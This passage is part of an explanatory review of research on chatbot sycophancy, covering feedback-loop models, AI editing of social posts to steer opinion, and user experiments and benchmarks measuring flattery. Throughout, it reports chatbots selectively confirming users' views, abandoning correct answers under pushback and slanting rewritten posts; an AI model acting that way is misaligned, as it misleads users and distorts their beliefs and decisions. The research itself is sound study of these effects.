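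A group locked into a "false" belief can still be close to the truth. Under the theorem, the group has no chance of settling on exactly the right number, but the theorem doesn't specify how far off it will be. In the example with a trust of 0.2, the final error is typically less than a tenth of the error in a single measurement, because the early errors of 100 people largely cancel out. They become far too confident in an answer that is nearly right. The final error would be much larger if their early measurements shared an error, but the model assumes independent errors.

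The condition is also harder to meet in a large population than it looks. With 100 people, trust slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI averages its users' confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ equals 1 ÷ (N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means people would have to trust the AI's stated confidence more than their own.

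The lock-in depends on the user having a wrong model of her source of information, as does the naive user's certainty in Chandra and colleagues' simulation. A user who knew that the AI had learned from her could subtract her own contribution. She could also ignore the AI and average only her own measurements, which would eventually lead her to the truth.

### Simulated people who consult an authority

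Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 agents repeatedly consulted an "authority". The agents and the authority ran on the same language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The authority learned its views from the agents, who believed it was an expert. The agents and the authority discussed four claims from a Reddit debating forum, including one that the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after a cancer diagnosis.

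In all four simulations, the agents' opinions converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Ginsburg simulation, the agents began in two camps, with an average opinion near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9.

The set-up may have produced much of this. The prompt told agents not to call the issue complex and to take "a unambiguous stance" in fewer than ten words, which left little room for a moderate opinion. Because every agent ran on the same model, any leaning of that model would pull them all the same way, as Probine and colleagues found in other simulated groups. Simple averaging can't explain the result, since it would not move a group's average from 0.5 to 0.9 unless a few agents on one side had most of the influence. A control run in which the authority ignored the agents' views would show whether the loop was needed.

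### Conceptual diversity after new GPT releases

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real use by analysing WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models through a free website over about a year. They reasoned that if new models reinforce what people already think, users' messages should become less varied when a new version arrives.

They used language models to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure of diversity is based on the size of the smallest branch that contains both concepts in a randomly chosen pair. The measure is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical. A value of 0.5 means roughly that all the concepts fit on a branch of about 2,300 concepts. The main analysis covered only the 2.5% of concepts most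 closely related to morality, politics or religion.

Over the whole year, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

In their main test, Qiu and colleagues used a regression kink design to check whether the slope of the trend in diversity changed abruptly when the website switched to a new version of the chatbot. Gradual changes, such as a slow shift in who uses the site, should not produce an abrupt change in slope. On the main measure of diversity, the trend turned significantly downwards at all three switches they could test. For one of these, the second GPT-3.5 Turbo update, the result was not significant on several other measures, and on one of those the estimated change was upwards.

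They then followed the most active 1% of users, comparing each person's messages before and after updates. They controlled for the date, the language, the length of conversations and how far each user was into her time on the site. Diversity was lower on all six measures after updates, but the difference was significant on only two (p = 0.035 and p = 0.030). Neither would remain significant after a standard correction for running six tests. On the main measure, which covered 181 users, p was 0.07.

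Several other explanations fit these results:

- **Different users.** A new version may attract new people or drive others away. The analysis of individual users addresses this, but its results are much weaker.
- **Different tasks.** Users may give a new version more of the work it does well. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people moved some tasks between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, though they doubt that this explains the large differences in value-laden concepts.
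- **Other events.** With only three dates, anything else that happened around the same time could account for a change in slope.
- **Other changes to the model.** A new version can differ from the old one in many ways. The data don't show whether it had learned from people whom earlier versions had influenced, which is the step that would close the loop.

The measure also records what people write about, not what they believe. Someone may stop asking a chatbot about religion without changing their religious beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why diversity falls. They think AI companies are well placed to get better evidence from randomised experiments, and suggest that outside researchers could run their own with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

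### An AI that edits what people tell each other

An AI can also shift a population's opinions without learning anything from it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) studied models that rewrite people's social media posts. Nine language models polished or drafted posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the writer's meaning. Automatic classifiers scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The models tended to push posts on the same topic in the same direction, for example towards gun control and against atheism.

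Their mathematical model is the Friedkin-Johnsen rule with an AI between the speakers. Each person holds on to her first opinion with weight s, and gives the rest to her friends' opinions as the AI has rewritten them. In the simplest version, the AI replaces an opinion x with mx + (1 − m)ν, which moves it part of the way towards the AI's own neutral point ν. If everyone is equally stubborn and equally influential, the average opinion shifts by

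(1 − s) ÷ (s + (1 − s)(1 − m)) × the average effect of one edit

Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.40 and the AI moves every opinion a tenth of the way towards 0.80. One edit raises the average by 0.04. If people keep 30% of their weight on their initial opinions, the average ends up at 0.48, so the network has almost doubled the effect. If they keep only 10%, it ends up at 0.59, and the average opinion has moved from against to in favour. The effect builds up because people take in their friends' edited opinions and write new posts that reflect them, which the AI then edits as well.

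Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated this on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with edits estimated from one of the language models. When 60% of users had the AI edit their posts, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the effect of a single edit. The network and the edits were realistic, but the users' opinions and the rule for changing them were assumptions. No people took part, so the study doesn't show whether edited posts change readers' minds or how often writers would reject the edits.

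In a separate test, they gave Grok 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, using the published instructions for a feature on X that explains posts to readers. Of Grok's statements about the pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post's view and 10% opposed it. For the pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. Most of the difference came from one instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without it, Grok no longer showed a significant bias towards either side. A company can therefore change the direction of such a bias by changing a sentence in the instructions, without retraining the model.

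### What each result depends on

The three models rest on different assumptions, so different changes would undo their conclusions.

| Result | What people fail to allow for | Would new outside evidence prevent it? | Does it need one shared AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast retraining leaves no reliably helpful training weights (Acemoglu and colleagues) | The AI's output overlaps with what they have already heard | Yes, on average | Yes |
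| Lock-in (Qiu and colleagues) | The AI has learned from them | Not if the trust condition holds | Only for everyone to share the same error |
| Editing shifts the average opinion (Tsirtsis and colleagues) | The AI has changed their friends' posts | Only in part, because each new edit adds to the bias | No, but the AIs must lean the same way |

The entry for outside evidence in the first row follows from a small change to the averaging rule. If people also give some fixed weight in every round to new, unbiased observations, the error in the consensus shrinks towards zero on average, whatever the training weights and however fast the AI retrains. This doesn't happen in the lock-in model, because confidence in existing beliefs grows exponentially and new observations get less and less weight. It is therefore important to find out whether people who use chatbots for years still give new evidence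 about as much weight as they did at first.

Sharing one AI can do harm even if people reason well about it. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) simulates users who judge in turn whether an online item is true, after seeing earlier users' judgments and an AI's verdict. In a crowd where some people trusted the AI too much and others too little, the crowd was right 85% of the time when everyone saw the same verdict from a strong AI, and 99% of the time when each user saw a separately generated one. With a weak AI, the figures were 77% and 88%. Separate verdicts help because their errors differ, so copies of one model that all make the same mistake would not help.

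### Sameness or polarisation

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a shared AI that learns from everyone leads individuals to the same belief, but the population's average belief can move. In the model of Batista and Griffiths, a chatbot that agrees with each user makes individuals certain of opposite things while the average stays where it started. A study would have to measure both the average and the spread of opinions to tell the two effects apart.

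Real chatbots probably reflect both the individual user's opinion and the average opinion of all users. Suppose a share k of each reply reflects the user's own opinion, overstated by a factor g, and the rest reflects the average. If users average their opinions with these replies, the differences between users grow only if k × g is greater than 1. With g = 1.2, more than 83% of the reply must reflect the user's own opinion for differences to grow, so even a fairly sycophantic chatbot could make its users more alike.

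The prediction of sameness also assumes that people of all kinds use the same model. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when they earned money for accurate answers. The paper describes how the models could move apart and attract even more one-sided audiences if each company then trains on feedback from its own users.

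To test the training step, Törnberg and colleagues made two copies of each small language model they studied. They trained one copy on simulated feedback that was 90% Democratic and the other on feedback that was 90% Republican. Depending on the model, the two copies then gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new survey questions on which the parties disagree. Some of that difference may be random, because the researchers didn't compare copies trained on the same feedback, but the average difference was always in the expected political direction. The 90% split was deliberately extreme, and lighter training produced differences of only 3% to 4%. Nobody has yet shown that such differences are large enough to change which model people choose.

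Polarisation can also arise within a single model. When Törnberg and colleagues trained models on feedback labelled with the user's party, one model changed its answer to about a fifth of the questions depending on whether the user was a Democrat or a Republican, while another did so for only 3% to 4%. Two people could therefore receive opposing political information from the same product.

One way to keep models from drifting apart is to train them all on the same pooled feedback. In a small experiment by Törnberg and colleagues, this reduced the share of questions on which two copies disagreed from 31.9% to 3.8%. But pooling also brings the models closer to the single global AI modeled by Acemoglu and colleagues, in which one badly chosen set of training weights misleads everyone at once.

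## Experiments that test the models on people

The models described so far predict different effects of a flattering reply. A naive user counts it as evidence, an informed user discounts it, and a user who averages opinions doesn't change her mind unless the chatbot expresses a more extreme opinion than hers. Since 2025, several research groups have had people talk to more and less sycophantic chatbots and measured what changed. Some found that flattery made people surer of themselves. The study with the widest range of decisions found that an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot brought people who leaned opposite ways closer together. Much of the difference between these findings comes from what the researchers compared the flattering chatbot with.

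### Examples chosen to fit a guess

Batista and Griffiths tested their own model, in which the user assumes that the chatbot's examples come from the world when they actually come from her hypothesis. They adapted Wason's 1960 puzzle, in which a participant sees the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and has to work out the rule behind them. A natural guess is "even numbers that increase by 2", and another example, such as 8, 10, 12, seems to confirm it. In their version, the rule was only that all three numbers had to be even.

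The 557 participants worked with chatbots running on GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, they saw three numbers, stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Everyone started with 2, 4, 6, so the chatbot supplied only two new examples. The table shows the results for four of the five chatbots.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
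|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To break the participant's stated rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's stated rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Without instructions about examples (default GPT) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The fifth chatbot had instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about examples, and 11.8% of its users found the rule.

People who used default GPT were about a fifth as likely to find the rule as those who saw random examples, yet they became slightly more confident. This supports the assumption that people don't allow for how a chatbot picks its examples. The chatbot that fitted its examples to the stated rule was also a factual sycophant, because every example it gave satisfied the true rule. It raised confidence by 10.5 points among participants who never found the rule.

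The evidence that confirmation prevents discovery is weaker. Discovery rates with confirming and disconfirming examples, 8.4% and 14.1%, did not differ significantly (p = 0.143). Default GPT did significantly worse than the disconfirming chatbot only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). Batista and Griffiths describe default GPT and the confirming chatbot as statistically equivalent, but they allowed a margin of 11.9 percentage points, which is twice default GPT's discovery rate.

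Random examples may have worked best because they were more informative, rather than because they were impartial. The sequence 2, 8, 14 breaks the rule "increases by 2" but still fits "increasing even numbers", which is also wrong. Three different even numbers in random order have a one in six chance of increasing, so two such examples would both increase only about 3% of the time. If the list was random in this sense, nearly everyone who saw it learned that the order didn't matter, but about 70% still failed to find the rule. In the model, impartial evidence eventually makes the user certain of the truth, but here two examples mostly just ruled out people's first guess.

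About 16% of participants who saw random examples left without giving a final rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming ones. If a similar share left without stating a final rule, and all of them would have failed to find it, the discovery rate for random examples would fall to about 25%, still far above the rate for default GPT. Participants also had little at stake, since they earned $1.10 for about five minutes' work and had no reason to be attached to a rule about numbers. Nobody attempted the puzzle without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether default GPT left people worse off than no help.

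### Decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann compared decisions made with and without a chatbot's advice. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $1,000 to put in a stock fund, how much money to share with a stranger, and how much tax someone owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes, usually opening with a ready-made message that stated their leaning. Some chatbots had only ordinary instructions, and others also had an instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

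The experiment tests whether people take slanted advice at face value. If they do, people who lean opposite ways should end up further apart after talking to a chatbot than they would have without it. The table shows changes relative to no chat, in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary.

| Measure | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's considerations that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
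| Change in the gap between the choices of people who leaned opposite ways | −0.22 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Change in the gap between their confidence in each direction | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Change in the size of errors on tasks with a right answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |

Without a chatbot, the gap between choices was 1.03 standard deviations, so the ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of it. The estimates pointed to convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks. Some of the average effect may come from three yes-or-no tasks, where random changes of mind alone can bring two lopsided groups closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty instead of their choices in those tasks, the gap narrowed by about 0.14.

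Most of the experts surveyed had expected the gap to widen. More flattery removed the convergence, although most of the experts who correctly predicted convergence had expected flattery to backfire and bring people even closer. If the trend between the two chatbots continued in a straight line, choices would start to diverge once about 80% of the considerations supported the user. This figure is rough because the more sycophantic chatbot still narrowed the gap when it ran on GPT-4o but not on GPT-5.2.

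Existing products seem to be below that level. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models, and all of them gave less one-sided first replies than the more sycophantic chatbot. 73.5% of them also gave less one-sided first replies than the ordinary chatbot.

The researchers attribute the convergence mainly to information. The gap narrowed more in conversations where the chatbot stated more checkable facts or, on tasks with a right answer, mentioned a number close to that answer. It did not narrow more in longer conversations, which counts against the idea that people benefited from time to think. These comparisons are correlational, because the researchers didn't control what the chatbot said in each conversation.

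The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 among people who used AI tools at least weekly and by 0.10 among the rest. Frequent users may have learned how much slant to expect, or they may give the advice more weight. Results for the more sycophantic chatbot help to separate these explanations. If infrequent users underestimate the slant, Conlon and Schwardmann's formula predicts that they should also converge less than frequent users with this chatbot, and by the same margin. But both groups converged by about 0.03. This fits the second explanation, because extra weight hardly matters when the advice has almost no net effect on the gap. The estimates are imprecise, but they give some reason to doubt that frequent users had learned to correct for flattery.

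### Choices and confidence

Most of the models predict degrees of belief rather than choices, so measuring confidence tests them more directly. After each choice, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants how sure they were that the right answer lay on one side of a fixed point, for example that they should send the stranger more than $1.50. The more sycophantic chatbot widened the gap on this measure by about 15%. The ordinary chatbot narrowed it slightly, but the narrowing was not significant after adjusting for differences between people and between tasks.

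Confidence can diverge in this way even when choices don't. Suppose a user's best guess is that she should send $2, with a standard deviation of $1, so she is 69% sure the right amount is above $1.50. If the chatbot's agreement halves the standard deviation without changing her best guess, she becomes 84% sure but still sends $2. The same thing happens in the echo-chamber model of Madsen and colleagues.

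Participants also became more confident that they had made the best decision, and their confidence rose at least as much with the more sycophantic chatbot as with the ordinary one. On tasks that had a right answer, they made smaller errors with the ordinary chatbot. With the more sycophantic one, the reduction in errors was no longer significant after the same adjustment.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people that found effects on political attitudes. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people talked briefly to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the default chatbot, a second with a version that affirmed their views, and a third with a version that questioned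 their views. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

The affirming chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning ones made them less so. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, chatbots without special instructions had no effect on attitudes. So in both studies, people became surer of their own side only when the chatbot was instructed to flatter them.

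### Agreement compared with criticism

In three experiments published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested how much a chatbot's verdict changes people's judgment of their own conduct. In two, participants imagined being someone Reddit voters had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an approving or disapproving chatbot. The table shows the difference between the approving and disapproving versions on seven-point scales.

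| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. The effects on ratings were smallest for real conflicts. A Bayesian user would show the same pattern, because she knows far more about her own quarrel than about one she has just read about and so has less reason to defer to the chatbot.

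These experiments show that people respond to what the chatbot says, as every model in this field assumes. They don't show how much of the difference comes from flattery. The one-point difference in the live chats could come entirely from approval raising people's belief that they were right, entirely from disapproval lowering it, or half from each. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, explaining that participants often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

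*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) made the missing comparison between sycophantic and neutral chatbots, using related outcomes. Among 1,099 people who discussed a conflict, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did.

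Two explanations fit both sets of results. Disapproval may have produced much of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found, in which case a sycophantic chatbot mainly deprives people of useful criticism. Or people may hear neutrality as approval, in which case making chatbots neutral would do little to help. Including a group that received no advice would help distinguish these explanations.

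### Facts, praise and perceived bias

In the Bayesian models, a reply changes beliefs only as evidence, so compliments alone should have no effect. Rathje and colleagues tested this in their third experiment, with 1,183 people. Some chatbots gave facts about the topic, while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation accounted for the effect on enjoyment.

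Other experiments had similar results. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments predicted the gap in choices better than ratings of how much the chatbot agreed with the user, and that ratings of flattery were the weakest predictor. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, a warm, human-like tone did not significantly change how right people felt. It therefore seems reasonable to model sycophancy as a way of selecting evidence, at least for short conversations.

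The informed user also has to suspect that the chatbot is slanting its replies, and many people don't seem to. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called approving chatbots "objective" or "fair", and approval had a larger effect on those who saw the adviser as more objective. These people resemble the users described earlier who judge a source by whether it agrees with them.

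Telling people that a reply comes from an AI is not enough to protect them. When Cheng and colleagues labelled identical replies as human or AI, participants trusted the AI-labelled replies less and rated them lower, but those replies affected their judgments about as much as the human-labelled ones. A Bayesian user who trusted a source less would give it less weight. Either trust ratings are a poor measure of the weight people give to advice, or people don't adjust that weight as the models assume. The label also told participants who had written the reply, but not that the writer would have approved of whatever they had done.

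### Three weeks of conversations

In simulations, a naive user becomes certain of a belief after a chatbot repeatedly agrees with it. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether any effect builds up in real users by assigning 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics on which the user's plan was questionable, so that approval could do harm.

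People who used the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but not significantly more than those who used the neutral one. Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. The only measure that rose from session to session was how well people felt the chatbot understood them, and it rose faster with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one.

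By the end of the study, people still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the neutral one. In a statistical analysis, feeling understood accounted for 59% of this difference, finding the conversations helpful for 48% and feeling good for 34%, while increased certainty did not explain it. These shares add up to more than 100% because the feelings overlap. The researchers didn't assign the feelings at random, so the analysis can't establish that they caused the difference.

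Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their social lives, rating their interactions with other people 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, but they did not spend less time with others. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected that it would take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked the problem through enough.

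This could matter because the earlier calculations, in which outside evidence can correct a deluded user's beliefs, held the amount of that evidence fixed. If flattery makes people feel they needn't ask anyone else, it could reduce that evidence as well as slant what they hear from the chatbot. So far the experiments have shown a change in how people feel about talking to others, but not in how often they do it.

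The study was not designed to produce a delusional spiral. Participants picked a topic from a list for each session, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so it couldn't build on a claim from the week before. The results therefore show that three weeks of agreement on various subjects did not make people generally more certain than neutral replies did, but the study did not test the effect of three weeks of agreement on one theory.

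### Whether users want more flattery

Some explanations of sycophancy assume that companies make chatbots more agreeable because users reward it. Whether people prefer a sycophantic chatbot depends on the alternative. In studies by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones and said they were 13% more likely to return. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred affirming chatbots to disagreeing ones. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one rather than the neutral or challenging one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

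Conlon and Schwardmann instead asked whether people wanted more flattery than they already get. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one, on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference was only marginally significant. These differences are tiny, but they are the opposite of what a race towards flattery would require. Using a newer model made more difference. People were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o.

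The findings are compatible if people like a moderate amount of agreement and ordinary chatbots already provide it. This would also fit Sun and Wang's (2025) earlier finding that sycophancy lowers trust in an already friendly chatbot. Cheng and colleagues also found that approval increased people's trust in the adviser's integrity less when the reply sounded warm and human-like.

If demand levels off in this way, training on users' ratings should raise the sycophancy rate to a certain level and keep it there. That fits the lack of an upward trend across the 102 models since 2024. It also means companies have little commercial reason to reduce sycophancy, as Cheng and colleagues argue. But users may prefer a higher level in personal conversations than in the economic decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied, where praise is of little use.

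Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that people choose to consult chatbots on the questions where flattery does most harm. Their participants were more willing to use a chatbot for complex tasks and tasks with a right answer, and less willing to use one for moral tasks. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in choices equally whether or not people had wanted its help.

### Why the results seem to conflict

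The studies differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Length | Main assumption tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Random examples | Finding a rule, and confidence in it | Three rounds | Users treat selected examples as a fair sample |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | Choices and confidence | Three minutes | Users take slanted advice at face value |
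| Rathje and colleagues | A chat about pets, or a disagreeing chatbot | Political attitudes and certainty | One brief chat | Replies work as evidence, not as praise |
| Cheng and colleagues | A disapproving reply | Feeling in the right, and willingness to make amends | One reply or eight turns | Users move towards the chatbot's verdict |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral chatbot | Certainty, and preference for AI advice | 12 conversations | Repeated agreement builds up certainty |

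The choice of comparison alone can reverse a conclusion. Suppose people rate their confidence in a plan at 5.0 out of 7 without advice, 4.8 after talking to an ordinary chatbot and 3.8 after talking to a critic. Researchers who compared the ordinary chatbot with no advice would correctly find lower confidence and conclude that the chatbot moderates people, while those who compared it with the critic would correctly find higher confidence and conclude that it makes people overconfident.

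The task also affects how much useful information the chatbot can add. It can calculate a tax bill or explain the risks of a stock fund whichever way the user leans, but in a private quarrel it usually knows only what the user has told it. Since a naive user is easier to mislead when honest evidence is weak, the same amount of flattery could be fairly harmless in a question about investments and harmful in one about a marriage. However, Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other decisions in their tasks.

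The shortness of the conversations does not fully explain the small change in confidence. If each agreeing reply had the likelihood ratio of 1.5 used in the simulation, a naive user who was 60% sure of a claim would be 92% sure after five of them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot sent between four and five messages per conversation on average, and the gap in confidence grew by only about 15%. People evidently responded much less than the simulated naive user, either because they discounted the flattery or because each reply was weaker evidence than in the simulation. Weaker evidence could still add up over hundreds of replies about the same claim, but none of these experiments had people discuss one claim for that long.

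## Weighing a model against a user study

The experiments and the simulations cover very different conversations, so when their results disagree, it is hard to tell which is misleading. Chandra and colleagues argue that nobody can be expected to resist a flatterer better than an ideal reasoner does, which would let us draw conclusions about people from the simulation alone.

### Whether an ideal reasoner sets an upper bound

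Chandra and colleagues write that their ideal Bayesians provide "a theoretical upper bound on the robustness we can expect from humans". Taken literally, this is false, because a user who ignores the chatbot never spirals at any value of π. She is safer than even an ideal reasoner with an impartial chatbot, because the ideal reasoner occasionally spirals after seeing misleading evidence.

Bayes' rule makes a reasoner as accurate as possible overall, but it doesn't minimise each kind of error separately. The user who ignores the chatbot never becomes certain of anything, whether true or false. The table uses the simulation's settings to show this for users who start at even odds and receive 100 replies from an impartial chatbot.

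| Weight the user gives each reply | Ends more than 99% sure of the truth | Ends more than 99% sure of the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| What Bayes' rule requires | 82% | 0.09% |
| Half of that | 38% | less than 0.001% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

A weaker version of the claim still follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a theorem about the best way to decide between two hypotheses. If a Bayesian reasoner knows how the chatbot produces its replies, nobody who sees the same replies can become certain of both fewer falsehoods and more truths than she does. If she is unsure of the sycophancy rate, this holds on average over the rates she considers possible.

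This version doesn't cover the naive user, because her model of the chatbot is wrong. At π = 0.5, 31% of naive users who keep talking indefinitely become certain of the falsehood, whereas a user who knew π would almost always learn the truth. A person who better understands how chatbots work can therefore outdo the naive user in both respects.

The surviving version also compares only what people conclude from the same replies. A person can get better replies by arguing both sides, or can close the chat and ask someone else. The informed user in the simulation does neither deliberately, so someone who reasons less well but has these habits might be safer.

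The simulation shows that someone can spiral without reasoning badly from what she believes about the chatbot. It gives no reason to expect that real people spiral at least as often as the simulated users. In the experiments, people responded to agreement much less than the naive simulated user would.

### Putting a number on sycophancy

The simulated rate of spirals depends on π, which Chandra and colleagues put at 50% to 70%. They took this estimate from *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), which tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on questions about mathematics and medicine. The researchers objected to the models' answers and counted every change between a right and a wrong answer as sycophantic. Such changes occurred in 58.2% of cases.

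In 43.5% of cases, however, the reply changed from wrong to right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which uses the same test, excludes these changes because they are "not clearly an error".

That leaves the 14.7% of cases in which the model went from right to wrong. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model was wrong from the start, so it understates how often the models abandoned a right answer. At least 43.5% of cases began with a wrong answer, so at most 56.5% began with a right one, and the models abandoned at least 26% of their right answers. The same data put the chatbots below the one-in-six threshold for a lasting false belief or well above it, depending on the choice of numerator and denominator.

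Even the 26% is not π, because an impartial chatbot also agrees with users sometimes. If it would agree with a given statement with probability b, and the real chatbot agrees with probability a, then

π = (a − b) ÷ (1 − b)

An impartial chatbot should almost never accept a wrong answer to a sum, so b is close to zero and π is close to a. In the vaccine simulation, an impartial chatbot agrees with a user who states the falsehood 40% of the time. An agreement rate of 58.2% would then mean a π of only 30%. Researchers need to know what the chatbot would have answered if the user had expressed no opinion to estimate π.

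A value of π taken from such a test also depends partly on how the test is written. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examined the *SycEval* objections using small open models. Some of the objections only tell the model that it is wrong, while others name a different answer. When the objection named an answer, the share of replies that followed the user rose by 14 to 50 percentage points. Moving the instruction about answer format from the objection to the question made one model give way more often and another less often.

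*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in longer conversations. In each conversation, a simulated user sent five messages, adapting to the replies and often repeating a request or pushing back. An automatic judge then looked for unjustified agreement, praise or advice. The share of conversations with at least one such failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

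These figures count conversations, whereas π applies to single replies, so they can't be compared directly with the estimate of 50% to 70%, though they look similar. If each of the five replies had the same independent chance of failing, the failure rate per reply would be only 6% to 19%. The chances were not equal, however, since 94% of the failures came after the first reply. The scenarios were also unusually hard, because Pulipaka and colleagues built each one twice and kept the version on which a DeepSeek model failed, if there was one.

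They also found that an instruction to prioritise accuracy, without any retraining, reduced GPT-6 Astra's failures from 27.4% to 3.1% of conversations, although the model then ignored or misdescribed users' feelings more often. Two products that run on the same model could therefore need very different values of π.

| Source | What counts as sycophantic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fanous and colleagues | Any change of answer after an objection | 58.2% of cases |
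| Fanous and colleagues | A change from right to wrong | 14.7% of all cases, or at least 26% of those that began right |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | At least one failure in five replies to a persistent user | 26% to 64% of conversations, depending on the model |
| Anthropic | An automatic grader's verdict on real requests for personal guidance | 9% of conversations |

Most research also measures sycophancy in the cases where the models predict the least danger. Of the 70 papers Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered chatbots openly agreeing with errors about checkable claims, and only 16 covered selective evidence or slanted framing on matters of opinion, where a chatbot can mislead without stating anything false.

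Reporting results for the whole range of figures in the table is more informative than picking the most plausible one, which would not settle the matter. If π is 6%, some naive users become certain of the falsehood but all eventually recover, whereas if it is 58%, more than 30% of naive users stay certain.

### Rare outcomes in short experiments

Suppose one person in 500 would develop a severe delusion under the conditions of an experiment. With 1,500 participants, the researchers should expect three cases, but the chance that they see none is 0.998 to the power of 1,500, or about 5%. An experiment of that size with no cases is therefore compatible with a rate of almost 0.2%, which would be about two million people among a billion users. As a rule of thumb, when no cases are seen, the highest plausible rate is 3 divided by the number of participants.

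Average effects hide such cases. If 0.2% of participants went from 10% to 99% confidence in a falsehood and nobody else changed, average confidence would rise by less than 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. If everyone else became one point less confident, the average would fall. Conlon and Schwardmann found that advice brings people's choices closer together on average, which is compatible with a small number of spirals.

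A larger sample would help only if the experiment created the conditions in which spirals occur. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants chatted for at most about half an hour in total, across ten unrelated decisions, whereas Allan Brooks spent some 300 hours on one theory. If spirals develop only after weeks on the same subject, adding more participants to such a short experiment would not reveal them.

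A small experiment could test whether ordinary people behave like the naive user. If people became certain of a falsehood as often as naive users do at π = 0.5, a few dozen participants who each discussed one claim at length would be enough to show it.

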